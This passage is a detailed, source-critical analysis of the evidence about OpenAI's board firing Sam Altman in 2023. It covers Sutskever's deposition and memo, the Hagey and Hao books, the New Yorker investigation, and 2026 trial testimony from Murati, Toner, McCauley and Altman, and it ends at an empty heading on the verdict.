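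The two books are closer on safety than their excerpts suggest. In both, the directors worry mainly about whether they can believe Altman. The excerpts suggest a clash of beliefs about AI because Hao's opens with the bunker and Hagey's with Peter Thiel's warning. Hao connects the directors' distrust to safety more explicitly. In her account, they reason that Altman's behaviour might be tolerable at an ordinary software company, but not at one that claims to be building AGI and asks the public to trust it. This difference is mostly one of emphasis and probably reflects how much space Hao gives to Sutskever, who cared about AGI more than anything else.

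Hagey's and Hao's accounts conflict on Murati's role. In Hagey's, the directors only counted on her help. Hao reports that when they asked her to take over, she said she was comfortable with the decision and indicated that she could help with Microsoft. She may have accepted the firing on the Thursday night and opposed it once she saw the reaction. Her later denial that she ever supported it would then be misleading about the first day but fair about the rest. The directors had an interest in remembering her as more willing than she was, and she had an interest in remembering herself as less willing. Hetzner and Ivanova read Hao as placing much of the responsibility on Murati and Sutskever, who failed to win over other executives. They could not reach Murati, and Sutskever did not respond.

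Hagey and Hao both take the directors' reasons seriously and think the directors carried out the firing badly. Hao gives them more credit for their deliberations but is harsher about their failure to foresee how effectively Brockman would mobilise the staff and how weak Murati's position would be. Hagey attributes the failure mostly to secrecy and personal misjudgment. Hao, drawing on her larger argument, adds that the directors' legal authority gave them little power when employees, investors and Microsoft could all resist it.

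### OpenAI as an empire

Hao argues that AI companies resemble colonial empires. They take data, labour, energy and water from people with little power to refuse, and justify this by promising to benefit humanity. She told Hendrix that each company, like each empire, claims that it is morally better than its rivals and so must outgrow them. Much of her evidence comes from far outside Silicon Valley. In Kenya, for example, she met Mophat Okinyi, who read sexually violent text so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. She began thinking about a book in mid-2022, before the firing, and later decided to organise it around OpenAI's story.

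Hao's comparison with empires affects her interpretation of the firing more than her account of who said what. She sees the firing as a power struggle among "a tiny handful of Silicon Valley elites" over a technology that concerns everyone. That view gives her no obvious reason to flatter Toner or Sutskever, and the bunker scene does not flatter Sutskever. It might make her quicker to interpret vagueness or overpromising by Altman as a way of gaining power, when it could also be carelessness. Deck found the argument compelling but noticed that it often fades into the background when Hao returns to events at OpenAI's offices. The conversations she reports depend on her witnesses, so readers can accept them even if they reject the comparison.

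The book's best-known error is about a proposed data centre in Chile. In November 2025, after Andy Masley and others checked her figures, Hao acknowledged that she had overstated its water use by a factor of 1,000 because of a unit conversion mistake. The error is serious, since the data centre is a central example in the book's empire argument, but it does not affect her account of the board. She does not appear to have issued a comparable correction to the chapters on the firing.

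Two other books cover the same period. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) is mainly about the rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind, and Gary Rivlin's *AI Valley* (2025) is about the race to make money from AI. Neither appears to add significant new evidence about why the directors fired Altman.

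## Ilya Sutskever's deposition: how the memo was made and what it corrects

Both books describe what Sutskever thought and feared in the autumn of 2023. On 1 October 2025 he testified about it himself, in a deposition in San Francisco for *Musk v. Altman*. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo against Altman, explained where he got the material, and admitted that he had checked very little of it.

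Only part of the transcript is public. It came out that November, when The Information reported on it. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a plain-text copy posted online for discussion, contains about 30 of more than 350 pages. On some of the missing pages, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had already questioned Sutskever about parts of the memo. The lawyers had agreed to return their copies of the memo, so at that stage outsiders knew only the headings and sentences that the lawyers read aloud.

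Molo wanted to show how badly Sutskever had thought of Altman, while OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, wanted to show that Sutskever had relied on hearsay. Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. That gave him some reason to go easy on Altman, so the damaging parts of his account deserve more weight than they would coming from, say, Musk. But he was confirming what he had believed in 2023, and nobody asks him in the released part of the transcript whether he still believes it.

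### A request for screenshots

Sutskever testified that he had talked to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley about Altman before he wrote anything. He told them his opinion, and they were concerned. One or more of them then asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request, but he could not remember when or exactly what D'Angelo had said.

This partly settles who approached whom. In March 2024, Sutskever's lawyer denied that Sutskever had approached the board about Altman. The denial is fair for the memo, which the directors requested, but not for the conversations that led to it. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, reported from the trial that Toner testified the process started when Sutskever reached out to her with serious concerns.

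If Sutskever remembers correctly, D'Angelo asked him for the screenshots used as evidence. D'Angelo was the one director with no known ties to effective altruism, and the only one who kept his seat afterwards. His request doesn't obviously fit the already weak theory that Toner and McCauley drove the firing for ideological reasons.

Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, and said he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it. He explained that he wanted to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". He answered "Termination" when asked what he thought the directors should do about it.

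Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email. He kept the discussions from Altman because he felt that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". He used the disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. When Molo pressed him on what he feared from a leak, he called it "a generalized concern". That is much milder than Hagey's "terrified", although a witness testifying two years later, with his lawyer beside him, may well choose milder words than he used at the time.

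Because the memo was secret, almost none of the many other people it named had a chance to read it and object. Sutskever does not seem to have considered this problem.

### What was in the two memos

On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". The lawyers' questions reveal at least six of the episodes he cited. Two involve Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who held senior jobs at OpenAI until 2020 and then co-founded Anthropic, so part of his case was at least three years old when the directors received the memo.

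| Part of the Altman memo | Charge | Where Sutskever got it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's exit from Y Combinator | The firm pushed Altman out for creating chaos and setting people against each other | Murati, repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap |
| "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" | Altman misreported Jason Kwon's view on safety review for GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, with screenshots |
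| "Pitting People Against Each Other": Daniela Amodei and Murati | Altman set the two women against each other | Murati |
| The same section: Dario Amodei against Brockman and Sutskever | Altman would not say yes or no when Amodei wanted to run all research and have Brockman fired | Not stated, but Sutskever was one of the people involved |
| Jakub Pachocki | Altman told Pachocki and Sutskever conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever himself, at least for what Altman told him |
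| "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" | Altman retaliated after Murati criticised him | Murati supplied a screenshot of her review of Altman |

Sutskever put two different complaints under one accusation, which made the pattern of lying look longer than it was. Misreporting a lawyer's opinion is dishonest if Altman did it knowingly, but failing to turn down Dario Amodei is indecision. Sutskever admitted that he did not know Amodei's exact conditions, only that they struck him as unfair and that he thought Altman should have rejected them outright.

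Only one of the six episodes concerns safety. thezvi read the transcript as further proof that the firing was mainly about lying and management, and the known parts of the memo support that reading. But the lawyers chose which parts to read out, and the 52-page memo could describe many more episodes. thezvi also quoted a defence of Altman by Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, which did not address any of the six. Achiam was dismayed by the "tawdry, extreme stuff" people would believe and predicted that Altman would turn out to be "no more flawed than anyone".

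Sutskever also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board, but much less is known about it. He said that his lawyers had a copy and, on their instructions, would not say who else did. At the end of the day, Molo complained that he had only just learned that the lawyers had the memo and had not handed it over. Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, replied that Musk's side had known about it for some time and had never asked for it. The two were still arguing when the session ended.

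The Brockman memo might explain why the directors removed Brockman as chairman. They announced his removal in the same statement that fired Altman, but gave no reason and let Brockman stay on as president. Sutskever's complaints about him, which Hagey had reported included "bullying", are a plausible reason. Without the memo, outsiders cannot tell how serious the complaints were, or whether Sutskever had checked them any better than the ones about Altman.

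### What Sutskever had not checked

Eddy's questioning weakened the credibility of the Altman memo. She began with the passage about Y Combinator. Sutskever had heard the story from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and not from anyone at the firm. He wrote it down for the directors and never asked Lightcap about it. On the same page, he wrote that Brockman "was essentially fired" from Stripe, the payments company. That claim also came from Murati, and Sutskever did not ask Brockman about it because it "didn't occur" to him.

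"I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said.

Sutskever had also not spoken to Kwon, whose opinion was the subject of the section on GPT-4 Turbo. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, and Sutskever replied that he had thought he knew at the time, but realised in hindsight that he didn't.

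Sutskever also had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who sat in on the meetings between Altman and Murati that he described as retaliation. He had listed another colleague, Peter Welinder, as a witness, but as far as he knew, nobody on the board had talked to Welinder. Elsewhere he had suggested that the directors speak to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether they had, and had not discussed it with them.

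Sutskever said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". But when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. She also asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, and he said that such knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

By Sutskever's own later standard, the memo was a list of leads, and it named people to interview. But the directors had it for only weeks before they acted, and they could not question many people without Altman hearing of it. WilmerHale's lawyers had criticised them for not conducting a full inquiry, and the deposition strengthens that criticism by identifying some of the people a full inquiry would have reached.

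Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience, though he had served on the board longer than any of the three independent directors.

### Which charges survive

The memo's claim about Y Combinator is very weak evidence. It reached Sutskever third-hand at best, and Paul Graham, who was there, has denied that the firm fired Altman. The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal found better evidence that Altman's exit from the firm was not smooth, but they did not get it from the memo. The story about Daniela Amodei and Murati is stronger because Murati was one of the two people concerned, though the directors had only her side of it. The charge of retaliation is also stronger because Murati knew who came to her meetings. But retaliation is a claim about Altman's motives, and Yoon might have given another explanation for attending.

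The charge about GPT-4 Turbo holds up much better than Eddy's questions suggest. Altman is accused of misreporting the legal department's opinion, and that doesn't depend on whether the model went through the DSB or whether he wanted it to. Murati had Altman's message in writing, had checked it with Kwon, and later repeated the accusation under oath. Sutskever was only passing the accusation on, so his ignorance of the episode is a reason to ignore him as a witness to it but doesn't make her account less credible.

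In the Pachocki episode, Sutskever knew first-hand what Altman had told him, but presumably learned from someone else what Altman had told Pachocki. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had perceived the conflicting statements as lying, Agnolucci objected and threatened to end the questioning, and Sutskever never answered.

A more general weakness is that the directors thought they were hearing from many people. The memo named Lightcap, Kwon, Yoon, Pachocki and the Amodeis, but much of the information in it about them had come through Murati. Sutskever's and Murati's complaints were therefore less independent of each other than two separate documents from two executives would imply.

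The directors' case did not rest on the memo alone, however. In January 2026 the court unsealed parts of several other depositions, and Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published extracts. A lawyer read McCauley a list of six incidents and asked whether each had contributed to the firing:

- Altman's foot-dragging over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his statement that the DSB had approved all three enhancements to GPT-4
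- his silence about the test in India
- his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release
- his account of what McCauley had supposedly said about Toner
- his claim that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review

McCauley agreed to all six, though she said the first had "exacerbated" their concerns. The lawyer had picked the items, so she might have put it differently herself. But she mentioned screenshots only for the last. Altman was supposed to tell the directors about GPT-4, India and ChatGPT, so they knew first-hand what he had and had not told them. Sutskever's failure to call Lightcap does not make that knowledge less reliable.

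Toner's deposition, in the same extracts, adds two more matters that the directors dealt with themselves. One is the OpenAI Startup Fund. Hagey had reported that a director came across the problem by chance, and Toner identified D'Angelo as that director. Investors and founders at a dinner asked him how the fund was structured. He emailed the board and some executives to find out, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned it. (Altman has said that he did not benefit from the fund.)

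The other is the attempt to remove D'Angelo, which Hao had reported in outline. In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest over Poe had grown too large. Toner says the board had already agreed that a director had to leave only if closely involved with a company training its own competing models, which D'Angelo's company was not doing. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo was causing confusion inside OpenAI by being both a customer and a director. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to get rid of a director who had begun to supervise them more actively. That is her interpretation, and Poe did compete with ChatGPT, but the emails should still exist.

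The evidence for the alleged lie about McCauley depends on Sutskever in a different way, because Altman is supposed to have told him the lie directly. Sutskever testified that he thought Toner's paper was a strange thing for her to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed her leaving the board with Altman, and at one point supported it. So he had no obvious wish to protect her seat when he checked Altman's story with McCauley, though he already wanted Altman gone.

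### Hagey's excerpt in front of its subject

Both lawyers showed Sutskever the Wall Street Journal excerpt from Hagey's book. He said he was not familiar with it, had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had. Eddy then read him two sentences about his own state of mind.

In the first, Hagey wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for a moment when "board dynamics" would allow the directors to replace Altman. Sutskever confirmed this, saying he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after the rapid departures of 2023. This supports what Loeber had guessed the day after the firing.

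Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", but objected to the word "planning" because removing him had not been feasible. This greatly weakens the theory that he acted out of hurt pride, because Altman promoted Pachocki in October 2023, and by then Sutskever had been thinking about a change of chief executive since 2022. It is also a reason for caution about the memo, since someone who has wanted a result for a year may not notice problems with screenshots from a colleague who shares his opinion.

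Sutskever's deposition differs slightly from what he later said in court. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he told the court he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. In the deposition, he said he had spent a year considering the matter and had collected the screenshots when directors asked for them.

In her second sentence, Hagey wrote that Sutskever was astounded by the staff's reaction because he had expected employees to cheer. Sutskever testified that he "had not expected them to cheer" and had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

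Hagey was right that Sutskever had been waiting to replace Altman and, if we believe him, wrong that he expected employees to cheer, though right that he had misjudged them. This is probably because of how she could have learned each thing. Sutskever would have had to discuss replacing Altman with the people whose votes he needed, and they could have told a reporter later. He may never have mentioned how he expected employees to react. A colleague who saw his shock on the Friday could easily have inferred that he had expected cheering, which also makes a better story.

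Sutskever's own version may not be true either. By 2025 he knew that more than 700 people had threatened to quit, and few people would want to admit that they had expected cheers. When a writer describes the thoughts of someone who did not talk to her, it is safest to read the passage as a report of what other people heard him say or believed he felt. Two sentences, chosen by a lawyer for OpenAI, are also too few to judge the rest of Hagey's account.

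The deposition also supports Hao's explanation of why Sutskever changed sides. In an extract that Heath published, Sutskever said he withdrew his support for the firing because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed", and Fortune (2026) reported that he told the court much the same. He denied having worried about his shares, which Heath noted were apparently worth about $4 billion at the time, judging by a text from Lightcap. It is reasonable to wonder whether they influenced him, but he already owned them on the Thursday, when he voted to fire Altman.

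### The merger talks with Anthropic

On Monday 20 November 2023, three days after the firing, The Information reported that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a merger while trying to persuade him to replace Altman. It cited one person with direct knowledge. Amodei quickly turned down the job, and it was not clear whether the merger idea had led to any serious discussion. *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (Dastin and Dugar, 2023), a Reuters report, cited two people briefed on the matter who said he declined both. The report included no comment from Anthropic, and OpenAI declined to comment.

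Sutskever placed the talks with Anthropic on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, and Sutskever then joined a second call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis. He recalled that Anthropic's side expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify, and that the talks ended after an "extremely brief" time. His account adds to the 2023 reports and is compatible with them, since Anthropic's leaders could have been interested in the offer on Saturday and declined it by Monday.

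Sutskever and Toner disagree about her part in the proposed merger with Anthropic. He testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of a merger than he was, and that Toner seemed the most supportive of all. After the transcript came out, she replied on X that this part of his testimony was false. She said she had not arranged the call, and she disputed that any of the other directors had supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quoted her reply but wrongly reported that Sutskever had identified her as the person who suggested the merger. He said he did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

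thezvi found Toner highly credible on this. Her own testimony, played to the jury in 2026, was that a merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", as Field and Lopatto (2026) recorded in The Verge's running coverage of the trial. Being willing to consider an option is not the same as supporting it, but on a hurried call, to a colleague who hated the idea, the two could have sounded alike. Who first picked up the phone remains unclear.

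Eddy may have wanted to use the episode to suggest that Toner had a personal connection to Anthropic, the rival that stood to gain. Earlier in her questioning, she had asked Sutskever about Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where Toner had once worked, and about Holden Karnofsky, who was associated with it and is married to Daniela Amodei. But all the accounts place the merger talks after the firing, when the directors urgently needed a chief executive, and nobody has produced evidence that they discussed a merger before it. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman out for longer than any other director is known to have, was "very unhappy" at the thought of Anthropic taking over.

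## The New Yorker's investigation and the testimony at the 2026 trial

At the end of 2025, outsiders knew Sutskever's memo only from the passages lawyers had read aloud. In April 2026, The New Yorker published an article by two reporters who had read his material. By mid-May, a jury in Oakland had heard sworn accounts of the firing from Murati, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Altman.

### What Farrow and Marantz found

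Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz worked for 18 months on the article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) gives its length as 16,000 words. The reporters interviewed more than 100 people and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. They also drew on about 70 pages of material from Sutskever and more than 200 pages relating to Dario Amodei.

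In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow told the magazine's radio programme that the memos that got Altman fired "are now in there". An article can quote only parts of a 70-page collection, so readers still depend on the reporters' selection. But Farrow and Marantz had no client to represent, unlike the lawyers who chose the passages for Sutskever's deposition.

Marantz said that people in Silicon Valley had wondered for years what Sutskever saw, and whether one thing explained the firing. He answered that there is "not one smoking gun", only many small, detailed examples of the same behaviour. This is the best reason so far to stop looking for a hidden cause, because Sutskever wrote the memo to get Altman fired, expected only three people to read it, and would surely have included any catastrophe he knew of.

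According to Farrow, most of their sources found that they could not rely on "any baseline of truth" from Altman, even about unimportant things. Colleagues recalled that he had apparently claimed to have been a champion table tennis player, but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said this was probably a joke, and it may well have been. A story like this mostly shows how closely people had begun to watch him. Farrow also said that Altman's honesty was almost "all anyone can talk about" after meeting him. If so, many of the 100 people interviewed had heard each other's stories, and there were fewer independent observations than interviews.

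The article also reported that OpenAI's leaders once discussed offering AGI to the highest international bidder and setting China, Russia and the United States against each other. Farrow said people threatened to quit over the plan. OpenAI replied that it was one of many ideas the company had considered for a time, and nothing came of it. In the radio interview, neither reporter linked the plan to the directors' vote. The plan raises questions about the leaders' judgement, whereas the directors had complained about Altman's candour.

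The papers relating to Amodei are similarly limited as evidence about the firing, because Amodei left OpenAI about three years before it. They can help show whether colleagues were making the same complaints about Altman before 2021, but not what the directors knew in 2023.

Farrow said Altman acknowledged having had "some problems with this", described himself as a people pleaser and said he had changed over time. Farrow did not find him especially Machiavellian, and thought he was reckoning with the consequences of wanting to please everyone. Some of the article's other sources used words like "sociopathic", while others saw only dysfunctional management.

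Altman replied publicly in a blog post that Friday, after someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his house. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reported that he called the article "incendiary". TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* quoted him as writing that he was "not proud of being conflict averse". He also regretted how he had behaved in the conflict with the old board. This went a little further than the "ham-fisted" of December 2023, but he was still apologising for clumsiness and had not admitted to misleading anyone.

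### Why 70 pages and not 52

At Sutskever's deposition, Musk's lawyer described the memo about Altman as 52 pages long, and Sutskever agreed. The New Yorker's figure of about 70 pages probably includes the separate memo about Brockman that Sutskever also sent to the board, which would make that memo about 18 pages long. Sutskever said he used a disappearing email because he worried that "those memos" would leak, and Farrow also uses the plural.

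This is an inference, because nobody stated the length of the Brockman memo at the deposition. The magazine could also have counted loose screenshots or used a copy with different page breaks. The figure of 52 pages is better supported. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the lawyers cite page numbers stamped on the exhibit, from 529 for the memo's second page to 570 for a screenshot near the end, which fits a document of that length. The two figures are not evidence that Sutskever wrote a second, longer version of his case against Altman.

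### Murati's testimony

The jury watched Murati's recorded deposition on Wednesday 6 May. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had exempted a new model from review by the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she testified that he had not. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, so this is the same incident that Hagey described and Sutskever put in his memo.

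Murati was the person Altman had told, and she was now accusing him in public, under oath and under her own name. Her testimony was about as strong as evidence from one side of a conversation can be, but she could not tell the jury what Altman was thinking, and the lawyer had asked only for her understanding.

Most of her testimony was about how hard Altman was to work for. She said he had trouble making decisions on "big controversial things" and told people what they wanted to hear, according to the Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She said her issue with him was not about safety but about "Sam creating chaos", and elsewhere in the deposition called her concerns "completely management related".

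This is odd coming from the witness who gave the clearest account of a false statement about a safety review, but she was probably describing what bothered her about having to run a company on information she couldn't trust. The directors relied on the DSB, so they could take the same incident more seriously as a safety matter.

Murati also said that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She supported his return because the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever gave much the same reason for coming to support Altman's return. Neither executive has said that the evidence they supplied against Altman was wrong.

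### Her complaints from September 2022

One exhibit was a list of complaints about Altman's management that Murati had written more than a year before the firing. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) dates the list to 30 September 2022 and reports that Murati apparently shared it with Altman.

She wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals produced "chaos and churn". She complained that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything fast because its priorities kept changing. Its main goal had become $100 million in revenue, and Altman's position was that "it didn't matter how we got to this number". She also asked him to bring his concerns to her directly rather than let her hear about them from others.

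One of Murati's complaints resembles the later accusations. She wrote that Altman often told her some team or person was failing, while also saying that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. She told him to "get informed" and to come to her when he was unsure.

Murati told staff in March 2024 that she had given Altman her criticisms directly before the directors asked for them, and the list supports this. It also supports her description of those criticisms as management-related. In the passages Field quotes, she accuses Altman of being disorganised and of going behind her back, but not of lying. Either her view of him got worse over the following year or she was more careful in a document he was going to read. A change of view is quite plausible, because the DSB incident came later.

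### The messages from that weekend

The trial exhibits also included 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. Murati was still interim chief executive when the exchange began, and Altman was trying to get his job back.

Altman told her that D'Angelo was looking for "a configuration" the board could accept, but that he and Nadella had rejected it and needed to prepare a "plan b". Later he asked whether things were going "directionally good or bad". "Directionally very bad," she answered. "Sam this is very bad." He offered to "just walk away" if that would help, and worried about "crazy lawsuits". She told him that the board wanted a new chief executive that night and had chosen a "rando twitch guy", meaning Shear. People online turned the exchange into jokes and songs, but other messages are more useful for understanding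 the firing.

In one, Murati told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. So by Sunday night the directors had explained themselves at length to at least one executive, although the staff thought that nobody had received an explanation. This doesn't quite contradict the employees' letter, which Murati was the first to sign, because the letter complained that the board had provided no written evidence. It is also consistent with her testimony that she had asked for a fuller justification, since she may have heard the reasons and found them inadequate.

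Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". So Altman knew about the letter before the directors received it, and had some say in when it was sent. Early on Monday, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had signed "our petition". Altman and Murati were using the letter as a bargaining tool, though the employees' support for him may have been entirely sincere.

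Murati's phrase about AGI bears on whether the firing was about safety. It closely resembles Sutskever's remark, reported by Hao, about whose finger should be on the button. Murati was paraphrasing the directors in a hurry and may have been repeating Sutskever's words. But she wrote the message within three days of the vote, before anyone was thinking about books or lawsuits. Her phrase supports the view that the directors thought Altman's dishonesty mattered so much because of what OpenAI was trying to build.

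Murati also confirmed to Altman that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. That probably helps explain why the directors replaced her as interim chief executive that night, since she was undoing their decision to fire him. The employees' letter condemned her removal.

Her messages to Nadella between 17 and 20 November were mostly one-sided. She told him that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently referring to the board's Sunday memo defending the firing. On Monday she asked him for a public statement of support to bring the team together and keep OpenAI from losing researchers "to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Musk).

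Microsoft's executives seem to have known much less than Murati about the board's reasons. On the Sunday morning Scott emailed Nadella and other colleagues the company's "best understanding" of what had happened. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) reproduced the email, which began with Sutskever, who Scott thought had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reported that Nadella told the court he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour, and that he called the firing "amateur city".

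Nadella and his colleagues were nevertheless discussing who should sit on OpenAI's next board. He acknowledged that they considered 14 possible members. The Microsoft group vetoed at least two, and one later joined. Altman was part of a text thread on the subject, in which Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, as GeekWire reported. Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions. Anyone negotiating a return would care who the new directors were, and the old directors were negotiating over the same seats. But Altman was helping to choose the people who would supervise him, together with a company that had invested billions in OpenAI, at a time when his supervisors had just accused him of misleading them. (Sutskever testified in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers.)

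### Toner and McCauley

Jurors also watched Toner testify on video. She said the board had removed Altman because of a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty and candor", his resistance to the board's oversight, his manipulation of its processes, and concerns about his management from two members of his senior team. She had given a similar account in 2024, and the main difference was that lawyers for both sides could now question her and a knowingly false answer would have been perjury.

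One detail of Toner's account of ChatGPT's release changed, though in both versions Altman had not told the directors about it. In her podcast interview she said that they had learned of the release on Twitter. In the deposition, according to the Business Insider report, she said that she first became aware of it when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both may be true of different directors, or she may have simplified the story for the podcast.

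Zilis, who was on the board at the time, supported her on that point, testifying that "the entire board" had raised concerns about the lack of communication before the release. Zilis has close ties to Musk, so her opinion of Altman deserves some caution, but she and Toner disagreed on very little else, and both were there. Zilis also said she was uneasy about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy start-up in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. They had disclosed their investments to the board, and she objected to the deal itself, so this testimony does not support the charge that Altman hid things.

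Toner criticised Murati more harshly than she had in public before. She called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing, and said she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them. Toner said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the decision, and did not see that her own support would do that.

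This fairly describes how much depended on Murati, but it is one-sided about her duty. She had criticised Altman's management, but testified that she had not asked anyone to fire him. The directors then needed her to defend their decision to a furious staff, which would have meant revealing herself as a source. Still, "passive" seems too mild, since her text messages show that by Sunday she was actively working for Altman's return.

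Fortune reported that McCauley also spoke to the jury about the decision to fire Altman. Her most useful evidence remains the list of six incidents from her deposition. Toner's "pattern of behavior" is hard to test, because a witness can describe a pattern without committing to any specific incident. The six incidents made up all or a large part of that pattern.

### Sutskever's year

Sutskever testified in person for about an hour on 11 May. His stake in OpenAI was then worth about $7 billion, and Musk's lawyers cited it when they asked the judge to let them treat him as a hostile witness. She refused, but gave both sides extra freedom in questioning him. Although the stake gave him a financial reason to play down his old complaints, Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and said that executives who lack correct information cannot reach "any grand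 goal".

Sutskever repeated his criticism that the board had rushed and was inexperienced, and added that it had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". Nobody had publicly criticized the legal advice before. If the lawyers told the directors to say as little as possible, that might explain some of their silence, but Sutskever did not say what the advice was.

According to Reuters, he also testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". This is difficult to reconcile with her 2024 statement that she had never supported the firing, although she may have discussed the idea without endorsing it, or even argued against it. But if he is right, she is unlikely to have been surprised by what he did with her screenshots.

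The Reuters report also shows how a quickly written court story can alter evidence. Its first paragraph says Sutskever spent about a year gathering proof of Altman's dishonesty for the board. The second says he had been *thinking* about removing Altman for at least a year, and the third says he prepared his document at the board's request. The second and third paragraphs match his deposition, but the first does not, unless he was collecting evidence for directors who had not yet asked for any.

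Other newsrooms described the same hour of testimony differently. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* said he had been gathering evidence for "months". The next day, RTÉ repeated the version in which he had gathered evidence for a year. It is more likely that someone writing quickly combined two of his answers than that Sutskever changed his account on the stand.

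A year of collecting evidence would suggest that Sutskever had been building a secret file on his boss since late 2022, long before any director was involved. The rest of the evidence better fits a more ordinary account, in which he had doubts for a year and then spent a few weeks collecting screenshots on request.

Press coverage of the testimony also contained smaller mistakes. Bloomberg Government reported that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, but she was talking about Altman. Business Insider and Reuters quoted her sentence about Altman telling people different things, but one has "a completely different thing" and the other "completely the opposite". These mistakes don't change the story, but they are a reason to prefer a transcript when an argument depends on a witness's exact words.

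### Altman's answer

Altman took the stand on Tuesday 12 May. Molo confronted him with what former directors and executives had said about his honesty. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner, along with criticism from earlier in Altman's career.

Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings", criticised how the board had removed him, and called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", according to ABC7 News. He said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations.

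Altman's denial was now under oath, which gives it more weight than his earlier comments to reporters. He denied intending to deceive, and nobody else can testify directly to what he intended. But his denial doesn't resolve most of the incidents. The directors could have been misinformed about which GPT-4 features the DSB had approved even if he never meant to deceive them. A misunderstanding could explain that incident, but it could hardly explain the alleged remark about McCauley.

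Taylor had vouched strongly for Altman the day before, testifying that he had been "forthright with me and the other board members". Taylor gave the example of OpenAI's 2024 deal with Reddit, the discussion site in which Altman owns a stake. Altman had recused himself from approving the deal, though he stepped in to calm the negotiations when they were heading towards a lawsuit. This example is more informative than Taylor's earlier general assurances because it describes Altman handling a conflict of interest openly, which the old board complained he had not done with the startup fund. He may have learned from the firing, as he told Farrow and Marantz he had.

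### What the verdict decided

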